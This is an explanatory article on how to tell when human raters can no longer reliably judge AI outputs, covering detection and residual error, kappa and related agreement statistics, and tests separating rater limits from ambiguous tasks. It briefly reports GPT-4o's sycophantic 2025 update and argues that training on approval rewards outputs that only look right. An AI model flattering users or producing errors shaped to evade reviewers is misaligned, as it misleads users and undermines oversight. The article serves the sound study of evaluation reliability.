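# Signs that people can no longer reliably evaluate AI outputs

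## What reliable evaluation means and how it can fail unnoticed

In human evaluation of AI, people judge what an AI system produces, such as an answer, a translation, a computer program or a report. Developers use these judgments to train models, compare them and decide which ones to release. Users also judge outputs whenever they keep one or throw it away. All of this depends on people being able to tell good outputs from bad ones. That ability can weaken as outputs become longer and more expert, and the ratings may still look normal for some time. This is why people look for measurable signs of the loss, such as a change in how often raters agree, or planted errors that nobody finds.

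An evaluator is anyone who judges an AI output. "Rater" means the same thing, usually where somebody collects the scores in bulk.

### Where people judge AI outputs

Human judgements of AI outputs have the widest effect when they are used to train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters typically see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer then trains the main model towards outputs that the second model scores highly. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) describe other uses for human judgements, such as filtering harmful material out of training data, and write that oversight of AI today "bottoms out in human judgement". They worry that the mistakes people make under time pressure end up in the model.

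Benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, need human judges wherever a computer cannot check the answer. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals from 44 occupations compared unlabelled pieces of work, some by models and some by people in the same trade. Each comparison took over an hour on average, and two experts gave the same verdict 71% of the time. The Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of real freelance projects, tests whether a paying client would accept the work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an attempt to automate this judging. The AI judge did well on the older models used to tune it, but then passed 17.9% of the projects by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while human judges passed 6.3%. Human judgment therefore remains the standard for now, so its accuracy matters.

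Before a release, companies also have their own experts try the model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes "vibe checks", in which experienced staff spend time with a new model to form an impression of it. It also describes small trials in which some users receive the new version and the company counts their thumbs up and thumbs down.

The last group is the users, who check outputs inconsistently. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) analysed 9,830 conversations with the company's model Claude from one week in January 2026. When Claude produced a finished artifact, such as a document or an app, users gave more detailed instructions than in other conversations but were less likely to check facts (by 3.7 percentage points) or to point out missing context (by 5.2 points). They may have tested the result elsewhere, where Anthropic could not observe it.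 In interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), however, users of AI agents said they skipped verification, often deliberately, when they were in a hurry or when little was at stake. Users who skip verification can miss errors they are able to find.

### Consistency and validity

Ten raters who all approve the same answer are consistent, but they may all be wrong. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) describes this distinction using terms from measurement theory. A measurement is reliable if it gives the same result when repeated, and valid if that result is correct. An evaluator's verdict is therefore valid if it matches the ground truth, which is the correct verdict on the output, established independently of the evaluator under test.

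Raters can be consistent with each other, which researchers measure as inter-rater agreement, or with their own earlier verdicts. Harvey and colleagues cite a count of more than 80,000 computational linguistics papers, of which only 56 reported the second kind of consistency. Researchers measure agreement between raters far more often because it requires a second rater but no ground truth. The researchers Harvey and colleagues interviewed knew that high agreement does not imply correct labels, but many pursued it anyway because outsiders expect to see it.

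Raters can agree and still be wrong when their errors share a cause, such as misreading the instructions in the same way or trusting the same surface features. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When only 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, the students missed 51.1% of those images on average. Taking the majority vote of seven students raised the miss rate.

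If each of three raters independently catches a given error with probability q, the majority catches it with probability q³ + 3q²(1−q). For q = 0.80 this is about 0.90, so the extra raters help. For q = 0.40 it is 0.35. When q is below one half, adding raters makes the group more likely to reach the wrong answer, and people who see only the majority verdict can't tell that this has happened.

### Detection, approval and residual error

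Measuring how well evaluation works requires three quantities. The model's error rate, p, is the share of its outputs that are wrong. The detection rate, d, is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators reject. The false alarm rate, f, is the share of correct outputs that evaluators reject. The false acceptance rate, 1−d, is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators approve.

Evaluators approve two kinds of output: wrong ones they missed, a share p(1−d) of the total, and correct ones they let pass, a share (1−p)(1−f). The sum is the approval rate. What a user or a company should care about most is the residual error, the share of approved outputs that are wrong:

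residual error = p(1−d) / [p(1−d) + (1−p)(1−f)]

An evaluator who rejects right and wrong outputs equally often (d = f) leaves a residual error of exactly p, so the review achieves nothing. The formula requires a right-or-wrong verdict, so it applies to essays and designs only after someone sets a threshold, such as the Remote Labor Index's standard of whether a paying client would accept the work.

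In a hypothetical example, an older model is wrong 30% of the time, and its errors are fairly plain. A newer model is wrong half as often, but its errors are subtler, and evaluators who caught 80% of the older model's errors catch only 40% of the newer one's. They reject correct outputs at the same rate for both models.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate p | 0.30 | 0.15 |
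| Detection rate d | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| False alarm rate f | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Wrong outputs approved, per hundred | 6 | 9 |
| Correct outputs approved, per hundred | 63 | 76.5 |
| Approval rate | 69% | 85.5% |
| Residual error | 8.7% | 10.5% |

The newer model makes half as many errors as the older one, but more wrong outputs are approved, both per hundred produced and as a share of approvals, because review catches a smaller fraction of them. Review caught 24 of the older model's 30 errors, leaving 6, but catches only 6 of the newer model's 15, leaving 9. Had the detection rate (d) stayed at 0.80, wrong approvals would have fallen to 3 per hundred and residual error, the share of approved outputs that are wrong, to 3.8%. The newer model leads to fewer wrong approvals than the older one only if d is above 0.60, and to lower residual error only if d is above about 0.51.

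People may plausibly catch a smaller share of a model's errors as it improves, because the errors become subtler and rarer, and people who seldom see an error get worse at finding one. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a hospital's screening service over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed at about 1% of cases. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six of them later read the same 100 cases in one sitting, where half showed cancer, they missed 12%. The clinic and the laboratory session differed in more than the frequency of cancer, so rarity may not explain the whole gap, and the exact figures should not be applied to AI outputs. But the students sorting blood cells showed the same tendency.

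Higher volume can increase the number of errors that get through. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes an agency whose harmful approvals would rise by half if AI tripled the number of applications it reviews, even if better screening halved its error rate. If people used the newer model in the earlier example three times as much as the older one, 27 wrong outputs would get through for every 6 before.

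### Why the failure is hard to see

The company in the example would see that its evaluators rejected 31% of the older model's outputs and reject 14.5% of the newer one's. The true error rates are 30% and 15%, so anyone who used the rejection rate to estimate the error rate would be almost exactly right both times, and would wrongly conclude that review is working well. Most of the outputs the evaluators reject from the newer model are correct. For every 100 outputs, only 6 of the 14.5 they reject are wrong, compared with 24 of the 31 they rejected from the older model.

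The raw agreement rate between evaluators would not reveal the problem either. If two evaluators judge each output independently at the rates above, they reach the same verdict on 77.8% of the older model's outputs and 77.5% of the newer one's. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, does fall.

The approval rate also can't show whether evaluation is still reliable. The newer model gets an approval rate of 85.5% when evaluators catch 40% of errors (d = 0.40). A much better model, wrong only 6.4% of the time, would get the same rate from evaluators who still caught 80% of errors. Residual error is 10.5% in the first case and 1.5% in the second. Telling the two cases apart requires ground truth on at least some outputs.

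Ground truth is missing where evaluators are weakest. Harvey and colleagues point out that if it were available for every item, nobody would need the raters. In practice, people have it for the items that are easy to check. Huyen observes in *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us* that most people can tell when a first grader's maths solution is wrong, but few can do so at PhD level. Similarly, a gibberish summary of a book is easy to spot, while checking a coherent one may require reading the book. One Remote Labor Index project asked for renders of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude, which only a judge who opened the file could see.

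*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes tasks that have no clear criteria for a good answer and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Reviewers of such tasks can correct only the errors they notice, so the errors that remain are the ones they missed. Training a model on human approval may further increase the share of errors that go unnoticed, because it rewards whatever looks right. The paper's examples come from AI safety research, but the argument applies wherever a model learns from the verdicts of a flawed judge.

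The obvious remedy is to test evaluators on items with known answers, but this can also fail. Two of the people Harvey and colleagues interviewed stressed that such items must represent the concept under study, or they will systematically fail to catch problems. In the running example, a company that tested its evaluators on the older model's errors would measure a detection rate of 0.80 and wrongly conclude that they were still reliable.

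Asking evaluators how sure they are does not help much in telling whether their evaluation is reliable. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They were confident while missing defects that caused no visible failure, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose those defects.

In April 2025, an OpenAI update to GPT-4o made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and fed their anger. The company's standard tests looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, but some of the expert testers felt that something was slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and relied on the test and trial results. It began a full rollback four days after the rollout started. The testers' suspicion was right, though we can't tell from a single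 episode how often such suspicions are false alarms.

### Leading signs, lagging signs and four tests

Economists call a statistic a leading indicator if it turns before the economy does and a lagging indicator if it turns afterwards. In AI evaluation, the event that matters is harm from a faulty output. A falling detection rate on test items is a leading indicator, provided somebody runs the test before release. Complaints and recalls are lagging indicators, which can be excellent evidence that evaluators failed but come only after the harm.

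Four questions decide how much any sign is worth:

1. Does it move when evaluators fail?
2. Does it stay still when they do not?
3. How early does it move?
4. What does it cost to collect?

The first two measure a sign the way d and f measure an evaluator, by whether it catches real failures and whether it raises false alarms. The approval rate does badly on both. In the running example, it rises when detection collapses, which most people would take as good news. It would also have risen, from 69% to 79.5%, if the evaluators' ability had not changed. People probably watch it because it is available immediately and costs almost nothing.

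Good evidence tends to take a lot of expert time. Patwardhan and colleagues collected nine comparisons on each of 220 tasks for every model. Each comparison took over an hour, so each model required roughly 2,000 hours of expert time. The amount of work also depends heavily on what is measured. A company would have to re-examine about 4,000 approved outputs from each model, using judges better than the ones who approved them, to distinguish a residual error of 8.7% from one of 10.5% with the usual statistical confidence. It would need only a few dozen outputs that it already knows to be wrong to distinguish a detection rate of 0.80 from one of 0.40.

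## How agreement between raters is measured and when it misleads

Raw agreement, the simplest measure, is the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. Careless raters can score well on it. Two people who each approve nine outputs in ten at random, without reading any, will agree on about 82% of them. Statisticians therefore correct for the agreement expected by chance, but they dispute how to estimate it, and the choice of method can determine whether the same ratings look excellent or worthless.

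### Raw agreement, kappa and alpha

Cohen's kappa compares raw agreement, Pₒ, with the agreement expected by chance, Pₑ:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

If one rater rejects a share r₁ of the outputs and the other a share r₂, then Pₑ = r₁r₂ + (1−r₁)(1−r₂). The two careless raters have Pₒ = Pₑ = 0.82, so their kappa is 0. Kappa is 1 when raters agree perfectly and negative when they agree less often than they would by chance.

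Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average disagreement between ratings of the same item, and Dₑ is the average disagreement between ratings drawn at random from the whole set. The researcher decides how much each mismatch counts. For approve-or-reject verdicts, every mismatch counts as 1. For scores from 1 to 5, researchers often use the squared difference, so a mismatch between 4 and 5 counts as 1, and a mismatch between 1 and 5 counts as 16.

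When two raters assign unordered labels and no ratings are missing, alpha matches Cohen's kappa only if both raters use each label at the same rate and the sample is large, because alpha pools their verdicts before estimating chance agreement. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to these statistics, slightly overstates the match by equating the two in all such cases.

Cohen's kappa suits two raters and unordered labels, such as approve and reject. Fleiss' kappa works for three or more raters, provided every item gets the same number of ratings. Krippendorff's alpha also allows missing ratings, so it suits crowd work, where each person sees only some of the items. Ordered scores can be compared using weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, or alpha with a suitable distance measure. For continuous scores, James lists the intraclass correlation, which is the share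 of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between items.

When scores are ordered, a statistic that ignores the order understates how much raters agree. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), three people scored a student policy chatbot's answers from 0 to 2. Fleiss' kappa was lower than alpha on the same ratings because the raters often split between 1 and 2 on correctness, which Fleiss' kappa treats as complete disagreement.

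### How rare errors lower kappa

In the running example, the error rate p falls from 0.30 for the older model to 0.15 for the newer one. The detection rate d falls from 0.80 to 0.40, and the false alarm rate f stays at 0.10. Suppose two evaluators judge every output independently.

The probability that both evaluators reject a wrong output or both approve it is d² + (1−d)². For the older model, that is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. For a correct output, the probability that they agree is f² + (1−f)² = 0.01 + 0.81 = 0.82. Raw agreement is therefore 0.30 × 0.68 + 0.70 × 0.82 = 0.778. Each evaluator rejects 31% of outputs, so chance agreement is 0.31² + 0.69² = 0.572, and kappa is (0.778 − 0.572) / (1 − 0.572) = 0.48.

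For the newer model, agreement on wrong outputs drops to 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52, but only 15% of outputs are now wrong. Raw agreement is 0.15 × 0.52 + 0.85 × 0.82 = 0.775, almost the same as before. Each evaluator now rejects 14.5% of outputs, so chance agreement rises to 0.752 and kappa falls to 0.09.

Part of that fall has nothing to do with the evaluators. If they had still caught 80% of errors, kappa would have dropped to 0.38 simply because the model made fewer of them:

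| | Older model | Newer model, detection still 0.80 | Newer model, detection 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection rate | 31% | 20.5% | 14.5% |
| Raw agreement | 77.8% | 79.9% | 77.5% |
| Chance agreement | 57.2% | 67.4% | 75.2% |
| Kappa | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.09 |

Counted this way, rarer errors account for 0.10 of the fall in kappa and worse detection for 0.29. The split depends on which change comes first. If detection had dropped first, kappa would have fallen from 0.48 to 0.12, and rarer errors would have lowered it by only another 0.03. Worse detection accounts for most of the fall in either order.

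For two independent evaluators with the same abilities, the calculation reduces to one formula, in which r is the rejection rate:

κ = p(1−p)(d−f)² / [r(1−r)]

The term (d−f)² measures how well the evaluators tell wrong outputs from correct ones, while p and r reflect the mix of outputs. With d = 0.80 and f = 0.10, kappa peaks at about 0.50 when the model is wrong around 40% of the time. Kappa drops to 0.20 when the model is wrong 5% of the time, and to 0.05 when it is wrong 1% of the time. If a company's models steadily improved, kappa would fall towards zero even if its evaluators stayed exactly as good.

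Real raters show the same effect. Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities*, had over 300 people judge the lengths of bars on a screen, so the researchers knew every right answer. They assembled the judgments into 384 rating sessions. As the split between answers went from 50–50 to 99–1, average kappa fell from 0.37 to 0.04, while true reliability, meaning agreement that did not come from guessing, stayed near 0.55. Raw agreement was a much better guide to true reliability, accounting for 84% of its variation, compared with 31% for kappa.

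I would be wrong to read this as a case for watching raw agreement on AI outputs.

 

Zhao and colleagues varied difficulty and rarity separately, but as a model improves, its errors plausibly become subtler and rarer at the same time. In the running example, raw agreement barely changes because these two effects cancel out.

Some statisticians don't think kappa is flawed. *Measuring agreement among several raters* (2023) cites Kraemer and colleagues, who hold that it is hard for any measure to be reliable when the things it measures are nearly all alike. The running example partly supports them. When one evaluator rejects an output from the older model, the other rejects it 64% of the time, compared with 31% for that model's outputs overall. For the newer model the figures are 22% and 14.5%, so one evaluator's rejection is a weak predictor of the other's. Kappa reflects this correctly. It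 misleads when someone compares two models with different error rates and takes the difference in kappa as a change in the evaluators' skill.

A popular remedy is Gwet's AC1, which uses the same formula as kappa with a different estimate of chance agreement. When two evaluators each reject a share r, that estimate is 2r(1−r). *The effects of delayed auditory feedback* uses AC1 instead of kappa because error rates were expected to differ between the experimental conditions, and the same problem arises when comparing an older model with a newer one. But in the running example, AC1 rises from 0.61 to 0.70 as detection collapses. It would also have been 0.70 if detection had held, so AC1 avoids the false alarm but doesn't reveal the real failure.

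Reporting agreement separately for each verdict is more informative. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) describes two veterinary ophthalmologists who examined the left eyes of 60 dogs and decided whether each dog was fit to breed. They agreed on 53 eyes (88%), yet kappa was 0.18. Agreement was 94% on "yes" but 22% on "no", because there was only one eye that both of them failed. The formula for agreement on rejections is 2a / (2a + b + c), where a is the number of items both raters reject, and b and c are the numbers that only one of them rejects. In the running example, agreement on rejections falls from 64% to 22%, and would have been 51% if detection had stayed the same. Rarity still affects this measure, but it does measure agreement on the verdicts that matter.

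### Agreement on Persian idioms

Hosseini, Yousefzadeh and Yaghoobzadeh (2026), in *FFE-HALLU*, reported rater agreement for each model they tested, which allows a check on real data. They asked six models to produce a Persian idiom or proverb for a given meaning, and to translate English idioms into Persian equivalents. Two native speakers labelled each output as correct, incorrect (a real idiom with the wrong meaning) or hallucinated (no such idiom exists), and a third settled disagreements.

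In the table, "κ from shares" is kappa calculated from the raw agreement and the final share of each label. For the first task, the calculation uses the outputs for human-written meanings.

| Model | Generation: raw | Reported κ | κ from shares | Translation: raw | Reported κ | κ from shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 91.5% | 0.84 | 0.85 | 90.2% | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 86.5% | 0.82 | 0.78 | 91.2% | 0.84 | 0.84 |
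| DeepSeek-R1 | 88.0% | 0.78 | 0.81 | 92.2% | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 83.5% | 0.72 | 0.74 | 88.1% | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Gemma3-27B | 87.5% | 0.66 | 0.81 | 89.1% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-235B | 94.0% | 0.58 | 0.87 | 95.9% | 0.58 | 0.64 |

On the generation task, Qwen3-235B has the highest raw agreement (94%) and the lowest reported kappa (0.58). Kappa falls when one label dominates, but Qwen's labels were not skewed enough to explain a value this low. Its final labels were 7% correct, 23.5% incorrect and 69.5% hallucinated, which gives a chance agreement of 0.54 and a kappa of about 0.87, the highest of the six models. For kappa to be 0.58, a single label would have had to cover about 92% of the outputs. Gemma's 0.66 has the same problem. Claude's 0.82 is impossible for an ordinary kappa, which cannot exceed about 0.80 with three labels and 86.5% agreement. Either some of these figures are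 wrong or they describe different sets of outputs.

The translation figures are consistent with each other, and they show the same reversal, with Qwen ranking first by raw agreement but last by kappa. 94% of Qwen's outputs were hallucinated, so two annotators applying labels at those rates would agree 89% of the time by chance. AC1 would rank Qwen first again, at about 0.96 against 0.87 for GPT-4.1.

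Qwen's kappa also depends on very few outputs. The percentages correspond to 193 translations, and the annotators disagreed on eight of them. If they had agreed on two of those eight, kappa would have risen to roughly 0.7.

Hosseini and colleagues explain the raw agreement figures by arguing that clear fabrications are easy to spot, while stronger models produce more borderline cases, which lowers agreement. Apart from Qwen's results, the tables offer little support for this. On the generation task, GPT-4.1 was the most accurate model but had the second-highest raw agreement. DeepSeek-V3 had the lowest, though it hallucinated more than any model except Qwen. On translation, the two models with the lowest agreement were also among the three that hallucinated most. Measured by kappa, annotators agree better on stronger models, which is the opposite of the paper's conclusion. The explanation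 may still be right, since the mix of easy and borderline outputs affects both raw agreement and kappa, but testing it would require comparing outputs of known difficulty.

### Raters who are wrong together

The calculations so far assume that evaluators miss errors independently. But a fluent error, such as an invented proverb that sounds authentic, may fool most people. If both evaluators of the newer model miss the same 60% of its errors, raw agreement rises from 77.5% to 84.7% and kappa from 0.09 to 0.38, although neither evaluator is more accurate than before.

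Cohen's kappa, which measures how much two raters agree beyond chance, can be the same for good and poor evaluators. Suppose 15 of every 100 AI outputs are wrong, and two good evaluators each catch 80% of the errors and reject 10% of the correct outputs. If they make their mistakes independently, their kappa is about 0.38. Two poor evaluators who each catch only 40% of the errors have the same kappa if they miss the same errors and independently reject 10% of the correct outputs. Yet each poor evaluator approves 9 wrong outputs per hundred, while each good one approves 3. If the poor evaluators also rejected the same correct outputs, their kappa would be 1, which means perfect agreement.

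In a less extreme and probably more realistic case, half of the newer model's errors are invisible to everyone, and evaluators independently catch 80% of the rest. The average detection rate is again 0.40, but kappa is 0.29. Rarity alone would produce a kappa of 0.38, so the difference is now small enough to overlook.

Raters can also agree on a wrong answer by coincidence. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, both raters chose the same wrong answer in about 1% of pairs when the bars were easiest to compare, and in 19% when they were hardest. In the hardest comparisons, more than a third of all agreements were wrong. Those raters were mostly guessing between two similar bars, so the figure doesn't include the extra agreement that a convincing error would create. James adds that tight deadlines can inflate agreement by pushing people towards superficial judgements.

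Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, developed error consistency, a way to detect shared mistakes. It applies the kappa formula to whether each verdict was right, rather than to the verdicts themselves. Chance agreement therefore depends on accuracy. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) calculates that two independent observers who are each right 95% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 90.5% of items. Geirhos and colleagues used the method on people who had to name the object in each image after seeing it for a fifth of a second. These people made mistakes on the same images much more often than expected by chance.

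In the original running example, with independent evaluators, error consistency rises from 0.02 to 0.22 because both evaluators now fail disproportionately on wrong outputs. If they had still detected wrong outputs as well as before, it would have stayed near 0.01. Error consistency therefore rises when detection worsens and is almost unaffected by how rare wrong outputs are. But calculating it requires ground truth, and a company that has ground truth can measure the detection rate directly.

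Agreement can also mislead when AI judges replace human raters. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a benchmark of riddles from many cultures, two AI judges agreed closely on which answers were right, but they shared about two-thirds of their errors, so a panel of such judges would look more reliable than it is.

### When a fall in agreement is an early sign

Kappa takes little effort to measure and is available before release. Detecting a fall from 0.48 to 0.09 with the usual statistical confidence takes somewhat over a hundred outputs from each model, each rated twice. Interpreting the fall is harder because there are only two measurements, the approval rate and kappa, and they depend on three unknowns: the model's error rate, the raters' detection rate and their false alarm rate.

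For example, a model that is wrong 5% of the time, judged by evaluators who catch 61% of errors and reject 12% of correct outputs, would produce the same approval rate, raw agreement and kappa as the newer model. But 2.3% of its approved outputs would be wrong, compared with 10.5% for the newer model.

The fall in kappa is much easier to interpret with an outside estimate of the error rate, for instance from specialists who examine a sample in depth. If the newer model is wrong about 15% of the time, evaluators who are as accurate as before and make mistakes independently should have a kappa near 0.38. A kappa of 0.09 would then be a warning that the evaluators have become less reliable. A kappa near 0.38 would be consistent with unchanged evaluators, but also with evaluators who miss the same errors.

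Mixing some of the older model's outputs into the new batch, without identifying them to raters, can help explain a drop in kappa. If kappa also falls on the older outputs, the raters or their instructions have probably changed. If it falls only on the new outputs, the cause lies in those outputs, which may contain fewer or subtler errors, or respond to more questions with several defensible answers.

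Side-by-side comparisons avoid the problem of rare errors. If raters choose between two answers shown in random order, each position wins about half the time, so kappa is twice the raw agreement minus one. Raters can still disagree often. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026), experts who ranked long research reports by different AI systems agreed 55% of the time. Raters probably also agree less when the systems are close in quality, so a developer who compares a new model with a near equal should expect more disagreement, even from excellent raters.

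Fixed thresholds for kappa are of little use here. The best-known scale, by Landis and Koch, calls values from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and values from 0.21 to 0.40 "fair". *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch acknowledged these cut-offs were arbitrary. On their scale, the evaluators in the running example would drop from moderate to fair just because the model improved. A company that wants an early warning should compare kappa with the value it would expect at the new error rate, and also report agreement on rejections. Steady agreement is weaker evidence that evaluation is reliable than a fall is that it isn't, because the errors most likely to reach users are those that every rater misses.

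## Telling evaluator limits apart from ambiguous tasks

Two raters may disagree about an AI output because they cannot tell whether it is good. They may also disagree because the question has several defensible answers, because the instructions left each rater to choose their own criteria, or because one of them was careless. A developer who sees agreement fall needs to know the cause, because using more skilled evaluators fixes an inability to judge but does little to settle a question of taste.

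### Four causes of disagreement

Some questions have no single right answer. Two careful editors can prefer different openings to the same speech, and further training won't change that.

Vague instructions cause the same kind of disagreement, but people can fix the instructions. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), graders wrote their own marking schemes for business cases, and their scores for one case ranged from 0% to 100%. Vagueness is hard to spot in advance. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes a programming benchmark in which many task descriptions allowed several valid readings, while the automatic tests accepted only one. Three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems to remove such faults, but some remained in the 500 that passed. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026)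 estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, another programming benchmark, are broken.

A rater who misses an error through carelessness could have found it with more effort, but one who lacks the ability to spot it would miss it however long they looked. Carelessness and inability become harder to distinguish when outputs are so long that nobody can check all of them with full attention.

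### Information or measurement error

Many researchers treat disagreement as measurement error. On this view, every output has a true score, each rating is that score plus an error, and more raters or better methods shrink the error. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025), in *MQM Re-Annotation*, worry that as translation systems improve, "evaluation noise" will hide the real differences between them. Disagreement between raters can be larger than the difference between the systems they are comparing. In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026), two experts rated AI systems' analyses of lung cancer data. Their ratings of the same analysis differed by 0.67 points on average, while the two kinds of system differed by 0.39.

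*Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) argues that disagreement between experts can reflect real diversity in professional judgement. It draws on Aroyo and Welty, who hold that disagreement can reveal an ambiguous item, and on Davani and colleagues, who found that majority votes can erase meaningful differences between annotators. Averages can erase them too. If half the raters give an output 1 and half give it 5, the average is 3, which no rater chose.

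Each view is right about some items. If a translation turns 15 milligrams into 50, the raters who missed it are wrong, and their verdicts don't reflect a difference in taste. But when raters split over whether a formal or a friendly tone is better, there may be no error to average away. The second view is risky for a company checking whether its evaluators are still reliable, because it gives the company a plausible reason to excuse raters who can no longer do the job.

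### Tests that separate the causes

The table shows what each cause predicts under five tests.

| Test | Several defensible answers | Vague instructions | Carelessness | Raters cannot tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same rater judges again | Mostly the same verdict | Mostly the same verdict | Verdicts change | Verdicts change if the rater was guessing |
| Clearer guidelines | Little change, unless a rule imposes an answer | Agreement rises | Little change | Little change |
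| Raters correct a finished annotation | Raters edit towards their own taste | Raters edit towards their own reading | Raters add errors they had missed, and agreement rises | Agreement rises if raters recognise an error once someone marks it |
| Experts judge instead | Disagreement persists | Disagreement persists, unless experts share a convention | Disagreement shrinks if experts take more care | Disagreement shrinks |
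| Checkable items against items of taste | Disagreement gathers on taste | Disagreement gathers where the guidelines are silent | Disagreement appears even on easy items | Disagreement gathers on hard checkable items |

No single test separates all four. For example, a careless rater and a guessing rater will both change their verdicts when they rate the same output again, while a rater fooled by a fluent error may repeat the same wrong verdict every time. Disagreement usually points to evaluator limits if it shrinks as raters gain skill or information, and to an ambiguous task if it persists among informed experts.

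The rule works only if the experts can judge the task. If they can't evaluate an AI output either, they will also disagree, and a hard question with a right answer will look like a matter of taste. The expert test becomes less reliable as models approach or pass expert level.

### Second looks at the same work

Riley and colleagues combined two of these tests. They used Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), in which professionals mark each error in a translation and label its type and severity. Three translators first annotated each news translation, either from Chinese into English or from English into German. One of the three then corrected their own annotation, and the other two corrected each other's. Translators also corrected annotations by two automatic systems. The researchers did not tell anyone whose work they were correcting.

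The figures below are percentages of the errors already marked, with Chinese–English first and English–German second.

| | Own annotation | A colleague's | An automatic system's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 11 / 10 | 25 / 21 | 29 / 25 |
| Changed | 8 / 6 | 13 / 12 | 23 / 28 |
| Kept | 81 / 83 | 62 / 67 | 48 / 48 |
| Added | 30 / 41 | 59 / 55 | 174 / 202 |

When translators were asked to correct their own annotations, they marked 30% to 41% more errors. They evidently had the skill to find these errors, so they had probably overlooked most of them in the first pass. However, asking people to correct finished work may also encourage them to look for something to add.

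The first two columns also allow a rough split between inconsistency and real differences. Translators deleted or changed 19% of their own marks and 38% of a colleague's in Chinese–English, and 17% and 33% in English–German. If they had the same skill and standards and differed only through lapses, they would change each other's marks about as often as their own. Inconsistency therefore accounts for about half of the apparent disagreement over existing marks. The true share may be higher, since translators who remembered their earlier decisions would have been less likely to change them.

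People who correct someone else's work may defer to it. To measure this, Riley and colleagues added false marks for major errors to one document per language pair, in places that none of the three annotators had marked. The translators left 13% of these unchanged in Chinese–English and 25% in English–German. A few people accounted for much of this. The median translator in English–German left 13.5% unchanged, while one left 79%. Careless or overly trusting raters like that one can lower the quality of a whole batch, and a company can find them by checking each person's results.

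Deference cannot explain the main result, because Riley and colleagues measured agreement between groups with no members in common. In first-draft annotations, the two groups agreed on whether one translation was better than, worse than or equal to another in 53% to 54% of Chinese–English comparisons and 57% to 58% of English–German ones. After both groups had corrected annotations, agreement rose to about 57% and 65%, but the translators still disagreed on at least a third of comparisons in both language pairs. The experiment can't show whether the remaining disagreement comes from taste or from errors that people miss twice.

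Experts also change their minds over longer periods. In a study by Lin and colleagues, nine experts scored business proposals that AI systems had generated from patents, then rescored some of them about three months later. Only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, while 25% fell by one point and 37.5% rose by one. These percentages are all multiples of one eighth, so the sample may have been as small as eight scores. In three months, the experts could also have learned something and revised their standards for good reasons. Rescoring after a week or two would be a better test of carelessness.

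### Clearer instructions

*Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) had five annotators score each of 30,715 possible replies. Annotators saw the conversation so far, the next line by a professional writer, and an alternative, usually by an AI model. They scored how closely the alternative matched the writer's line in content and style, and whether it was a reasonable reply. All five annotators agreed on about 25% of items, and Cohen's kappa averaged 0.33.

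Full agreement among five people is a demanding standard. If each annotator independently gave an item's most common score 76% of the time, all five would give it on only about 25% of items (0.76⁵). Kappa also tends to be low on the question about reasonable replies, because annotators found most of the replies reasonable.

Carelessness probably explains little of the disagreement, because annotators agreed most on the random replies and the reworded copies of the writer's own line. People who clicked at random would have disagreed on these too.

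The instructions are a more likely cause of the disagreement. In paid pilot studies, participants found a five-point scale for style confusing and struggled to rank one reasonable reply above another, so Subasic and colleagues switched to three levels for style and a yes-or-no question for reasonableness. Fewer options raise raw agreement by themselves, since two random answers match 20% of the time with five options and 50% with two. A developer can test whether clearer guidelines help by changing the wording while keeping the scale the same.

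Careful people could still disagree when following the final instructions. One criterion for equal content is that the second reply contains all the information in the first. A later tip caps the score at 3 out of 5 if the second reply also adds detail, even relevant detail. AI replies are often wordier than human ones, so this conflict could have affected many items.

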